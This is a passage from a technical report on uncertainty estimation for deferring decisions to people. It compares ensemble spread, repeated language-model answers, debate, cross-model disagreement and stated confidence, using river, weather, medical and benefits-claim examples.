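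Disagreement can also be too large. If the training data contain no information about some feature of a case, a network may keep its random starting weights for that feature. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) finds that, in a linear model, the variance among members then depends on the scale of those weights. Doubling the scale quadruples the variance, even though the information about the cases hasn't changed. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that the method doesn't compare new cases with the training data. Developers therefore have to test whether members disagree more on unfamiliar cases.

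### River flows beyond the record

Gallant and Wilson ran such a test on river forecasts. They trained ten networks to predict daily flow in 269 unregulated catchments in western Canada. Each prediction used a year of rainfall and temperature data, along with fixed catchment properties such as area and slope. They trained the networks on data from 1980 to 2005 and tested them on about 878,000 catchment-days from 2013 to 2022.

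Their measure is the inverse of the spread–error ratio, calculated after subtracting the average error of each group of days. A value of 1 is still ideal, and 2 means errors are twice as large as the spread implies.

| Days in the group | Error divided by spread |
| --- | --- |
| Lower nine-tenths of observed flows | about 2.1 |
| Highest tenth of observed flows | 5.8 |
| Lowest tenth of predicted flows | 2.1 |
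| Highest tenth of predicted flows | 4.3 |
| Observed flow above the 99th percentile of the training years | 10.4 |
| Observed flow above the training maximum | 17.9 |

The rows for observed flow exaggerate the problem, because days fall into the high groups partly because the river rose further than the networks predicted. Grouping by predicted flow avoids this and is the only grouping available before the event. The factor of 18 comes from 603 catchment-days that nobody could have identified in advance, but it still describes the floods a warning service would most want to get right.

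Some of the excess above 1 would appear even with a perfect ensemble of this type. River gauges are less accurate in floods, with typical errors of 10 to 20 percent. These networks were also trained on squared error, so their spread leaves out the ordinary noise in daily flow. Gallant and Wilson give more weight to the factor's growth than to its level, and gauge error alone is too small to explain that growth.

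No single multiplier can correct the growth. Across the lower nine-tenths of predicted flows, error rose in proportion to the spread raised to the power 1.3, so when the spread doubled, the error went up about two and a half times. If the office's awards behaved the same way, a spread of 5 euros would mean a typical error of 10 euros on a small award and 20 on a large one. The chance of being more than 20 euros out would be about 5 percent for the small award, which is the office's limit, and 32 percent for the large one.

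The ranking looks much better. Gallant and Wilson's discard test gave these results, with the root mean square error on the remaining days as a percentage of its original value:

| Days removed | Ordered by spread | Ordered by predicted flow | Perfect order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29% | 35% | 14% |
| 20% | 18% | 22% | 8% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 8.5% | 2.5% |

Random removal left the error almost unchanged. Gallant and Wilson call the spread's ranking near-oracle, or close to perfect. This slightly overstates the result, since after the first 10 percent is removed, the remaining error is twice what a perfect ranking would leave. A bigger problem for the ensemble is that ranking by predicted flow alone, which one network could do with a tenth of the computation, achieves most of the same reduction in error. The biggest errors occur when rivers run high, so almost any number that rises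 with the flow will rank them highly.

Spread had a clearer advantage over predicted flow among the highest tenth of observed flows. Removing 10 percent of those days left 61 percent of the error when they were ranked by spread and 67 percent when they were ranked by predicted flow. A perfect ranking would have left 21 percent.

Good ranking is also little evidence that the spread is the right size. Errors exceeded the spread in all 269 catchments. In the tenth of catchments where the spread ranked errors best, they exceeded it by a median factor of 3.45, the highest of any tenth. An agency with a fixed number of forecasters could reasonably use this spread to choose which rivers they look at. An agency that used it to call a forecaster whenever the expected error passed some limit would call far too rarely, and its records would contain few or no floods large enough to correct the rule.

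### Why some ensembles get the size right

In AI weather models, spread can match error quite closely. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, started from Aardvark Weather, a model that turns raw observations into a single forecast. They added random noise to the part that reads the observations and Monte Carlo dropout to the part that carries the weather forward. They made seven dropout runs for each of seven noise draws, which gave an ensemble of 49 forecasts. The ratio of spread to error was 1.03 after one day and 0.93 after ten, without any later correction.

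Haynes and colleagues trained their network on squared error, and dropout had a ratio of only 0.36 in their comparison. Almeida and colleagues kept dropout on during training and used the fair CRPS as the objective, which penalises an ensemble that is too narrow. This difference in training probably explains more of the gap between the two results than dropout itself does. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) likewise feeds random noise into a weather model and trains it on the CRPS, and its 50-member ensemble has ratios close to 1.

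Two systems that resample noise without such an objective do much worse. In *Flood forecasting using a physics-guided conditional denoising diffusion probabilistic model*, Sallam, Coe and colleagues (2026) predict flood depths near Chicago with a model that refines random noise into a map. They ran one trained model 20 times with identical inputs. In *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting*, Nagashima, Bannai and colleagues (2026) did the same 16 times to predict rain over the next one to two hours, using a model trained mainly on squared error.

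| System | What differs between members | Spread–error ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almeida and colleagues, days 1 to 10 | noise in reading observations, plus dropout | 1.03 falling to 0.93 |
| Almeida and colleagues, starting time | noise in reading observations only | 0.60 |
| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, day 1 | starting conditions and the physics | 1.24 |
| Sallam and colleagues | noise inside one model | 0.35, 0.45 and 0.73 |
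| Nagashima and colleagues | noise inside one model | about 0.43 |

These systems forecast different things over different periods, so the table can't isolate the cause. Training on a distribution score doesn't guarantee good calibration, since the noise in reading observations in the second row was also trained on the CRPS. Resampling can sometimes work, as Sallam and colleagues cite global weather models of the same type as theirs that produce well-calibrated ensembles.

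Sallam and colleagues suggest that their ensemble also needs varied rainfall, which would matter in real forecasting, where future rainfall is unknown. But the lack of it can't explain the low ratios in their test, because the same observed rain drove both the model and the detailed simulation they used as the truth. A more likely cause is error shared by all 20 members, since they come from one trained network. The rank histograms support this explanation. In one version, 33 percent of the reference depths were below all 20 members, and in another, 31 percent were above all of them. In a reliable ensemble, each figure would be about 5 percent.

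Choosing an ensemble by its ratio can also mean choosing a less accurate one, as their three versions show. The versions with ratios of 0.35 and 0.45 used a coarse physics simulation as a guide and had typical errors of about 5 centimetres. The version with the best ratio, 0.73, had no guide and a typical error of about 16 centimetres. Similarly, Almeida's ensemble has a better ratio than ECMWF's on the first day, but its CRPS is 71 percent worse.

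ECMWF's ratio of 1.24 indicates overdispersion, and FourCastNet 3 is also slightly overdispersed for the first 24 hours. Overdispersion costs the office less than underdispersion. Suppose the office reviews every award with a predicted standard deviation of at least 10.2 euros, the point at which 5 percent of awards should be off by more than 20 euros. With a ratio of 1.24, the real standard deviation at that point is 8.2 euros and the chance of a wrong award is 1.5 percent. Reviewing such an award costs 10 euros and saves an expected 3 euros.

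Varying the inputs shows how much an uncertain input matters. If a claimant's rent is hard to read, the office could run the networks with several plausible figures. It should track the resulting spread separately from the total. When Almeida and colleagues withheld the most influential satellite instrument, the part of the variance due to reading observations rose by 66 to 84 percent over the first four days. The total variance changed by no more than 4 percent, so anyone monitoring only the total would have missed the loss.

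### Networks left over from cross-validation

Training ten networks to measure their disagreement is expensive, but many developers already have several from cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into five parts and train five networks, each tested on a different part that was left out of its training. Developers may be tempted to keep these five networks and call them a deep ensemble.

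*Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) audited 14 studies of uncertainty in software that outlines organs and tumours on medical images. Seven of them described cross-validation networks as a deep ensemble. Each network in such a set is trained on a different 80 percent of the data, so the networks may disagree about a rare tumour only because one of them was not trained on an example that the others were.

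The researchers trained both kinds of ensemble, with five networks each, on pelvic MRI scans, abdominal CT scans and photographs of the retina. Their outlines were about equally accurate. The true deep ensembles were statistically significantly better calibrated on all three datasets, with calibration errors of 16.7, 18.3 and 17.9 percent, compared with 19.3, 19.6 and 19.9 percent for the other kind. The gain was much smaller for referring whole cases to a doctor. The area under the risk–coverage curve (multiplied by 100) fell from 9.7 to 9.3, from 4.6 to 4.4 and from 5.7 to 5.5, and none of these improvements was statistically significant.

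The cross-validation networks' one advantage was on the CT and retinal images, where their uncertainty was a slightly better match for the places human experts disagreed. On images from other hospitals or unusual patients, neither kind of network was consistently better.

The leftover networks may therefore be good enough for an office that only wants to sort claims. But the office can't set a threshold on one kind of ensemble and use it on the other, because the same claim will have a different spread in each. It also needs a verification set that none of the five networks trained on, because each claim in the original data was in the training set of four of them.

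### Spread against a learned rule

A developer can also train a network directly to decide when to defer. In learned deferral, "ask a person" becomes one more answer that the network can give, and a penalty set during training controls how readily it does so. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two such systems with five uncertainty signals on about 101,000 photographs of the back of the eye. About 3 percent of the photographs showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve.

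One signal was a single network's own probability. The other four were the variance of ten outputs from

- a deep ensemble
- Monte Carlo dropout
- SWAG, which samples sets of weights from around the end of one network's training
- a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of values for each weight.

The test was whether balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes, rose on the images each system kept.

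On ordinary test images, both learned systems deferred the right cases at first, but one deteriorated at a deferral rate of around 15 percent and the other at around 40 percent. One of them had learned a shortcut and mostly deferred diseased eyes, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. As more images were deferred, accuracy rose as intended with SWAG, the Bayesian network, and the single network's probability, but fell steadily with dropout. The deep ensemble was the best classifier before any deferral, with an AUROC of 0.852 for telling diseased eyes from healthy ones, but Wundram and Baumgartner found SWAG the most promising for deferral.

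The entropy split helps explain why the single network did well. A probability near 50 percent reflects all the uncertainty the network has detected, while the variance of the ensemble's ten outputs measures only their disagreement. A fairer comparison would have used the ensemble's average probability as its uncertainty signal.

The researchers blurred the images or added noise to move them outside the training distribution. Blur made little difference. With noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved as they deferred more. The learned system with the shortcut lost accuracy at every deferral rate, and the other learned system sometimes deferred fewer images when the researchers lowered the penalty for deferring.

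This supports the researchers' view that uncertainty signals handle unfamiliar data better, but artificial noise is a mild form of unfamiliarity. On photographs from a camera absent from the training data, every system classified so badly that the researchers saw no point in testing deferral. The deep ensemble, for example, recognised 4 percent of the glaucoma cases.

The study also found that the deferral rate was hard to control. Most of the uncertainty values lay close to zero, and a slight change in the threshold sometimes made the deferral rate jump to 100 percent. For the Bayesian network, useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. The learned systems' deferral rates were no easier to control. The researchers trained ten versions of each system with different cost settings, but few had high deferral rates.

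An office that can review 1,000 claims a week can't use a threshold that sends caseworkers either a handful of claims or all 10,000. It can avoid most of this problem by ranking claims by how much the networks disagree and reviewing the top 1,000, provided the software stores the disagreement values with enough decimal places to prevent ties. If claims need an answer as they arrive, the office can use the value of last week's 1,000th-ranked claim as the threshold and check each day how many claims it sends for review.

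## Using repeated answers from language models

Repeated answers from one language model can differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The simplest signal is agreement, the share of answers that match the most common one. If seven of ten answers favour paying a claim, agreement is 70 percent.

Software can count matches easily when the answer is an amount or a choice between "grant" and "refuse". Sentences are harder, because ten answers can use different words for the same decision. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, use a simple version with three steps:

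1. Draw k answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one follows from the other, according to a separate model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another.
3. Let p be the share of answers in each group, and calculate the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p.

Suppose the office asks ten times whether a claimant whose partner has moved in still qualifies for housing support. Seven answers amount to "yes, in full", two to "yes, at a reduced rate" and one to "no". The semantic entropy is

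−(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.16 bits.

If all ten answers meant the same thing, the entropy would be 0. If the software compared exact wordings and no two answers matched, the entropy would be 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples, even if the answers all meant the same thing. Pishehvar and colleagues divide the entropy by this maximum to compare results from different numbers of samples, which gives 0.35 in this example.

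Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. Ten answers split seven to three have an entropy of 0.88 bits, while ten split seven, one, one and one have 1.36 bits, although agreement is 70 percent in both cases. When the only possible answers are "grant" and "refuse", the office can again count votes instead of calculating entropy.

### Temperature, seeds and the number of samples

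Developers control the randomness with a setting called temperature. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, so ten answers are nearly identical and the entropy is close to zero for every claim. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied. Agreement of 80 percent means different things at different temperatures, so the office has to set its threshold using answers generated at the temperature it will use.

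*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) recommends giving each sampled answer its own random seed. When all the questions in one pass through a test shared a seed, groups of questions tended to be right or wrong together, which didn't happen with separate seeds. An office that reused one seed for a whole batch of claims would not change any single claim's chance of error, but its weekly error count could vary more than expected.

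Taking more samples makes the measured agreement more precise. If a model would favour payment in 70 percent of its answers, the share in a sample of ten is typically off by 14 percentage points, and in a sample of fifty by 6. An answer that the model gives 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of being missing from a sample of ten, but only an 8 percent chance with fifty. The added precision applies only to how much the model's answers vary. If its most common answer is wrong, that answer will still be the most common in a larger sample.

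Sampling can also stop early when the answers already agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) simulated such a rule on stored answers and found that it needed an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, without increasing the majority answer's error rate.

Whether sampling is worth its cost depends on who takes the deferred cases. Pishehvar and colleagues consider a small model that can pass questions to a large one. If a large-model answer costs γ times as much as a small-model answer, drawing k samples and passing on a share r of the questions costs k + rγ, while sending everything to the large model costs γ. Sampling is therefore cheaper only if

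γ > k/(1 − r).

If the small model answers each question ten times and passes 30 percent of questions to the large model, this saves money only if an answer from the large model costs more than 14.3 times as much as one from the small model. In one of the pairs tested, the large model was about twelve times the size of the small one, so if cost is proportional to size, using the large model for every question would have been cheaper.

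A caseworker's review costs 10 euros, so sampling is more likely to pay off in the benefits office. At an invented price of 2 cents per answer, nine extra answers for each of the 10,000 weekly claims would cost 1,800 euros a week, as much as nine uncaught errors. A signal based on repeated answers would have to save at least that much more than a signal that needs only one answer.

### How well agreement finds errors

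*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that in Farquhar's tests on open-domain questions and longer texts, semantic entropy detected errors more reliably than the probabilities a model assigns to its own tokens. The paper also reports that a system that answered selectively became more accurate overall.

Pishehvar and colleagues used semantic entropy to predict a small model's mistakes on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, with an AUROC of 0.871. Using it to choose which problems went to the larger model raised accuracy by up to nine percentage points over choosing the same number at random. Semantic entropy also predicted mistakes well on artificial arithmetic problems, but a rule based only on the number of digits and operations in the question did just as well. On GSM8K, semantic entropy clearly beat a difficulty measure based on the number of steps in the worked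 solution, so it seems to add information beyond difficulty there.

Token probabilities can still be the better choice for short answers. *The First Token Knows* (2026) compares confidence calculated from the first token of a single answer with agreement among ten sampled answers. It tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of 1,000 factual questions. First-token confidence had the highest AUROC in five of the six comparisons and was within 0.002 of the best in the sixth. Its lead was smaller on the set with longer and more varied answers.

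Results are mixed on whether agreement between repeated answers predicts correctness better than a model's stated confidence. Ding compared three signals on 50 difficult science questions answered by GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability the model gave to its answer being true, but with so few questions these differences could be due to chance. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence did better. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.920 for a DeepSeek model and 0.959 for Claude Sonnet, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three extra samples. Three extra samples can give only four different scores, so many answers get the same score. Each model also made fewer than ten errors, which is too few to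 establish which signal is better.

### The same mistake every time

In the same study, all three extra samples repeated the original mistake in different words for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. These included one error about a boxer and one about the origin of the ambulance.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. A model that makes up a date will probably give a different one next time, but a model that has learned the wrong date will repeat it, and its semantic entropy will be zero. Similarly, ten answers about an award can all leave out the disability supplement that the ten trained networks missed.

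Ding's main experiment shows how common this can be. In a graduate course, 53 students drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 265,000 in total. Some of the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In 77 percent of cases, at least 80 percent of the answers from the largest model, GPT-4.1, agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. Acting on one of these high-agreement answers would have cost the benefits office an expected 96 euros.

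GPT-4.1 was also more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate. Its average agreement was 89 percent, compared with 82 percent for mini, but its majority answer was right 48 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for mini. A smaller check on Anthropic's models, with 48 questions and ten samples each, gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement but was slightly less accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6. When agreement was at least 80 percent, Opus was wrong 36 percent of the time and Sonnet 20 percent. A few questions seem to be ambiguous or have the wrong answer listed, so the true error rates are probably somewhat lower.

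Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of the majority answer stayed the same across orders for only 56 percent of questions with GPT-4.1 and 35 percent with mini. Ali found an extreme case in a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81 percent of the time. An office that lists "grant" before "refuse" in every prompt could mistake a bias toward the first option for certainty. Changing the order between samples would make that bias show up as disagreement.

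### Thirty draws worth about one

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of a model's error all its answers share. They used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drink. Fifteen open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave 2.51 million answers to 529 problems. Each model answered most problems about 350 times, in teams of 2 to 30 identical copies that had not yet communicated.

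The study measures errors in powers of ten, so an estimate that is ten times too high has an error of 1 and one that is a hundred times too low has an error of −2. It writes the error of draw k on problem j as

error = μ + cⱼ + uⱼₖ.

Here μ is the model's average error over all problems, and cⱼ is how far its average error on problem j differs from μ. Every draw on that problem has both of these in common. Only the residual uⱼₖ changes from draw to draw. If A is the variance of cⱼ across problems and B is the average variance of the residuals, the common share of the variance is

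ρ = A/(A + B).

The median ρ across the fifteen models was 0.906, so 90.6 percent of the variance was common to all of a model's draws on a problem. Averaging N draws reduces B to B/N but leaves A unchanged. The effective number of draws, meaning the number of fully independent draws that would give the same squared error, is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For thirty draws this is 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1. Even with unlimited draws it could not exceed 1/0.906, which is also about 1.1.

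The real teams did as badly as the formula predicts. Averaging the base-10 logarithms of thirty answers reduced the typical error by a median of 1.7 percent, and by 5.4 percent for the model that gained most. The same averaging would have cut the error by 74 to 79 percent if each model's answers had been centred on the right value. The residuals of teammates were almost uncorrelated, so the copies were giving independent answers centred on the wrong value.

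All fifteen models tended to guess too close to a million, overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones. This tendency explained a median of only 17 percent of the common part. Correcting each model's estimates with a straight line fitted to problems with known answers removed the overall bias μ but left the common part almost unchanged. Mistakes in the answer key don't explain the common part either, since the researchers flagged only 5.5 percent of problems as possibly mislabelled.

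These figures imply a spread–error ratio, which Fortuna and Bertalanič do not report. The following derivation ignores the overall bias μ. Set the total variance to 1, so that the variance within a problem is 0.094 and the common part is 0.906. The mean of thirty draws then has an expected squared error of 0.906 + 0.094/30 = 0.909. Corrected for ensemble size, the average variance of the draws is 31/30 × 0.094 = 0.097. The ratio is

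√(0.097/0.909) ≈ 0.33.

The typical error is therefore about three times what the spread implies. The same calculation for each model gives ratios from 0.12 to 0.52, and including the overall bias would make them lower.

Raising the temperature improves this ratio without making the answers much better. For Qwen3-8B, the ratio implied by the published variances for ten draws rose from 0.20 at a temperature of 0.4 to 0.29 at 1.0, while the error of the ten-draw average fell by less than 1 percent. Across the four models in this test, the typical range of the middle half of a team's answers grew from 0.10 to 0.44 powers of ten, while the team's error changed by about 1 percent at most.

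Even when the ratio is low, the spread could rank estimates usefully if the models' draws differ more on problems where the common error is large. The study did not test whether they do. For river flows, the spread did identify the worst estimates to some extent.

The common share also depends on the task and the model. It was only 19 percent for gpt-oss-20b on 15 questions about the number of objects in a container. Thirty draws were then worth about 4.5 independent ones and cut the error by 21.7 percent. The study switched off the models' extended reasoning and included no frontier systems, so an office using a current model would have to measure the share itself. For numerical answers, it can do this by drawing repeated estimates on its verification set and calculating A and B.

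### Debate removes the disagreement

Developers sometimes let copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own, hoping that discussion will correct mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with teams of five over three rounds, counting the independent answers as round one.

| Measure, in powers of ten | One model | Five before debate | Five after debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
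| Typical range of the middle half of answers | – | 0.211 | 0.014 |
| Common error (standard deviation) | – | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Average error of the final estimate | 2.281 | 2.251 | 2.233 |

Debate reduced the typical disagreement between copies by 93 percent but did not reduce their shared error, which remained at a factor of more than 400. For twelve of the fifteen models, at least three of the five copies gave exactly the same number on half or more of the problems. The total gain in accuracy over a single answer was 2.1 percent, and it required fifteen times as much computation.

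A second set of runs used a prompt stating that agreement was not the goal and that the models should change an estimate only to fix a specific mistake. Disagreement still fell by 78 percent. When each copy could see only its own previous answer, disagreement increased, but accuracy improved by at least as much as it did with debate. The small gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from reconsidering the answer, not from the discussion. Because of a software fault, some teams saw a garbled version of a teammate's number, but excluding those teams gave the same results.

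An office that uses debate should therefore measure disagreement before the copies of the model see one another's answers. Five copies may start out split three to two and finish unanimous, so an office that looks only at the final answers will miss this sign of uncertainty.

### Asking several different models

Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

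Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If an office replaces both of its models with more accurate ones, each may therefore make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may overlap more.

Random choice is a low baseline for how often two models pick the same wrong option, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and models favour certain letters. Ding accounted for the letter preferences by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 science questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of those 14, or 71 percent, compared with 38 percent after shuffling.

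*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but with fifteen models and four options, some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses.

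The paper's conclusion that voting does not help is true for anyone who already knows which model is best, but the vote beat the fifteen models' average of 74.6 percent by almost ten points. The vote also gave the weakest model, at 57.7 percent, the same weight as the strongest. Fortuna and Bertalanič found much the same with Fermi problems. Mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6 percent compared with teams made of copies of a single model, but none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried beat a team of copies of the most accurate model.

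For deferral, complete agreement matters more than the majority vote. All fifteen models were right on 95 of the Colombian questions and all were wrong on five, so when they all chose the same option, it was right at least 95 percent of the time. This is far more reassuring than GPT-4.1's agreement with itself, although the two tests used different questions. But an office that accepted only unanimous answers would have deferred about two-thirds of the questions.

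Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, had sixteen models from ten families write interpretations of fifteen invented psychotherapy cases, a task with no single right answer. They measured how similar the texts were and converted the result into an effective number of distinct texts, which would be 1 if all sixteen were identical and 16 if they had nothing in common. The average was 1.69. Running a single model repeatedly gave 1.43, so using sixteen models added little variety.

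The absolute number is low partly because all the texts discussed the same case in the same prescribed format, so the comparison with 1.43 is better evidence. The models also did not disagree more on the cases that a psychotherapist had written to be open to several interpretations. A clinic that called in a supervisor only when the models differed could therefore miss the cases where a second opinion would be most useful.

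### A useful alarm but weak reassurance

When a question has exactly one right answer, disagreement between samples proves that some of them are wrong. If ten samples split seven, two and one among three different answers, at least three are wrong, and all ten may be. If all ten agree, they are either all right or all wrong, and the agreement alone can't show which.

Ding's results on the science questions fit this well. The last column of the table is calculated from the published shares and overall error rates.

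| Model | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Wrong among the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | about 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | about 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason step by step | 59% | 28% | about 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | about 65% |

When agreement was low, the error rate was roughly the same for every model, at 62 to 70 percent. When agreement was high, the error rate varied much more across models, from 28 to 50 percent. An office that changes models could probably keep treating disagreement as a reason to call a caseworker, but it would have to check again how far it can trust agreement.

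Disagreement between answers is a less reliable signal for deferral when several answers are acceptable. Two good summaries of a claimant's file can differ in content, and a system that defers whenever summaries differ would waste caseworkers' time. Disagreement also fails as a signal if the grouping step separates answers that mean the same thing. For example, "yes, in full" implies "yes" but not the reverse, so the two-way implication test puts them in different groups. Pishehvar and colleagues reduce this problem by extracting a short final answer before grouping.

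Claims with unanimous answers all tie, so they can't be ranked for review. In the earlier discard test, with 80 errors in 1,000 claims, suppose the ten samples disagree on the 100 most doubtful claims and are unanimous on the other 900. Reviewing the 100 claims costs 1,000 euros and catches 40 errors. The other 40 errors cost 8,000 euros, for a total of 9,000. The signal in the earlier example could also identify the next 200 claims worth reviewing, which reduced the total to 6,200 euros. With only the ten samples, the office can't tell those 200 claims from the other 700.

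A second model can break some of these ties. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared a signal based on ten answers from one model with a signal based on two answers from each of five models, so both used the same number of answers. The cross-model signal measures how much a model's answers differ, on average, from those of the whole group. If the assistant refuses a claim every time and another company's model grants it every time, the assistant's answers don't disagree with each other, but comparing the two models reveals the conflict.

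Across ten tasks and five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the mixed signal had a higher average AUROC on every task. Even among the 5 percent of answers where a model's repeated answers agreed most, the wrong answers differed more from other models' answers than the right ones did. In an analysis chosen after seeing the data, Ali likewise found that two larger models flagged Qwen2.5-7B's errors better than 100 of its own samples did.

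When each system kept the 80 percent of answers it rated most certain, the mixed signal raised accuracy from 66.2 to 69.2 percent on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. But it lowered accuracy from 75.0 to 73.0 percent on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The signal worked best on tasks where different models tend to give the same right answer but different wrong ones. If both models learned the same misconception or outdated benefit rules, the second will repeat the first one's mistake. The office can check for this by counting how many of the assistant's unanimous errors on the verification set the second model also makes.

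## Using the confidence a language model states

Stated confidence adds only a few words to an answer the office already pays for, while sampling ten answers or consulting a second model adds to the cost of every claim.

### Ways of asking

The most common way to have a model state its confidence is to ask for a percentage. In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues ended each multiple-choice question by asking for a letter and a number from 0 to 100, where 25 means a pure guess among four options. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues asked for a probability for every option and rescaled the numbers if they did not add up to 100 percent.

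Other prompts ask the model to state its confidence in words. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and assigned them evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. "High" then counts as 0.83, so an office with a threshold of 0.95 could act only on answers marked "very high".

If the answer is an amount, users can ask the model for a range. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked models for ranges that should contain the right answer 90, 95, 99 or 99.8 percent of the time. The benefits office could ask for a 95 percent range around each award and act on the model's answer only if the whole range lies within 20 euros of it.

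The office can also have the model check its answer in a second turn, which is called self-verification. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, gave each model the question and its own answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability the model assigned to "True" as the signal. This version requires access to token probabilities.

A language model generates a percentage, phrase or range to express its confidence in the same way as the rest of its answer, by picking tokens that are likely to come next. It does this without checking how often similar answers were right. Rounding is one sign of this. In one of Michael's tests, 91 percent of the numbers from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61 percent from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People round in the same way, and models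 learn from text that people write. A model that always rounds to multiples of five can give only two values at or above the office's threshold, 95 and 100.

### What the tests found

ConfidenceBench, built by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, has 200 unpublished questions, 50 each on physical puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103.

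Guessing at random with 25 percent confidence every time would score 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Its stated confidence was either about 25 percent or 80 to 100 percent for nearly all its answers. Refusals can't explain these poor scores, because the researchers counted each refusal as a random guess with 25 percent confidence.

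One volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7 percent of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7 percent confidence in every answer. Its actual score was 28 percent better than that benchmark. The volunteer was right on 66 to 71 percent of the questions (the published overall and category figures disagree), which gives a benchmark of 0.21 to 0.22, and scored about 50 percent better than that. The volunteer's confidence was therefore more informative than the model's, though one person can't represent people in general.

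Michael and colleagues registered their plan before testing eleven models from 2024 and 2025. The models' confidence averaged 88 percent and their accuracy 79 percent. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where they were right 58.6 percent of the time, but all except Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident on easy science and reading questions. Psychologists found this pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard–easy effect.

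The researchers built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. The prompt gives a person's sex and current age. The model estimates the age at death and the chance that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real chance. For the 1-year range, the models' confidence averaged 34.2 percent and the real chance was 9.6 percent. For the 20-year range, confidence averaged 80.5 percent and the real chance was 92.0 percent. Stated confidence therefore rose by less than 6 points for every 10-point rise in the real chance.

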